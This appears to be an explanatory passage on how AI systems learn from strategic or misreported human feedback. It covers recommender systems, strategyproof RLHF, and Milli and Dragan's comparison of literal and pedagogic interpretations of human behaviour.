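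Users do have a stake in the policy, but their influence varies. A listener who trains her own recommendations gets the full benefit of steering them, so the model of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry fits her case. Someone who rates answers from a chatbot shared by millions has almost no influence alone, and so has little reason to lie. Strategyproof RLHF best suits small panels whose members care about the result, and organized groups of users who can coordinate their ratings. It can also apply to annotators with strong political views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and a developer needs a different remedy for each problem.

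### Interpreting feedback as a message

A learner that accounts for why people misreport their preferences can infer more from their feedback. If a music service inferred that a user gave the Blink-182 song a thumbs-up only to get more punk, it would play more punk and drop the song itself. But the same inference about a sincere fan would lead it to drop a song that person loves.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two ways of interpreting behaviour. In its example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on grass is allowed, and at first treats both possibilities as equally likely. If grass is allowed, a person who simply wants to reach her goal uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who wants to teach the robot always uses the grass. When the person uses the pavement, a robot that interprets her literally lowers its probability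 that grass is allowed to one-third. A robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to zero, which is badly wrong if grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement.

The best combination is a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot share a goal, a robot that interprets a teacher literally does at least as well as one that interprets a literal person as a teacher. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as if she had not tried to teach. A robot that wrongly expects teaching does no better than a literal robot would, because the literal interpretation is already the best response to a literal person.

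They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own moves, and others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count too. The literal robot inferred the dangerous tiles slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The literal model fit the behavior of about 30% of the people who were trying to teach better. Giving the other robot a model that predicted people's moves better did not improve its inferences.

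The proof does not cover raters with conflicting goals, but the developer faces a similar risk with them. Suppose the developer suspects rater 5 of exaggerating and treats her lead of 3 as 0.8. If she really feels that strongly, long answers have the higher total reward and the correction leads to the wrong policy. Using the median would lead to the same wrong policy, though the developer would not have to guess who is lying.

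When users want good recommendations, removing their reason to misreport may be simpler. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. A listener who could tell the service that she likes a song but doesn't want more like it wouldn't need to skip it.
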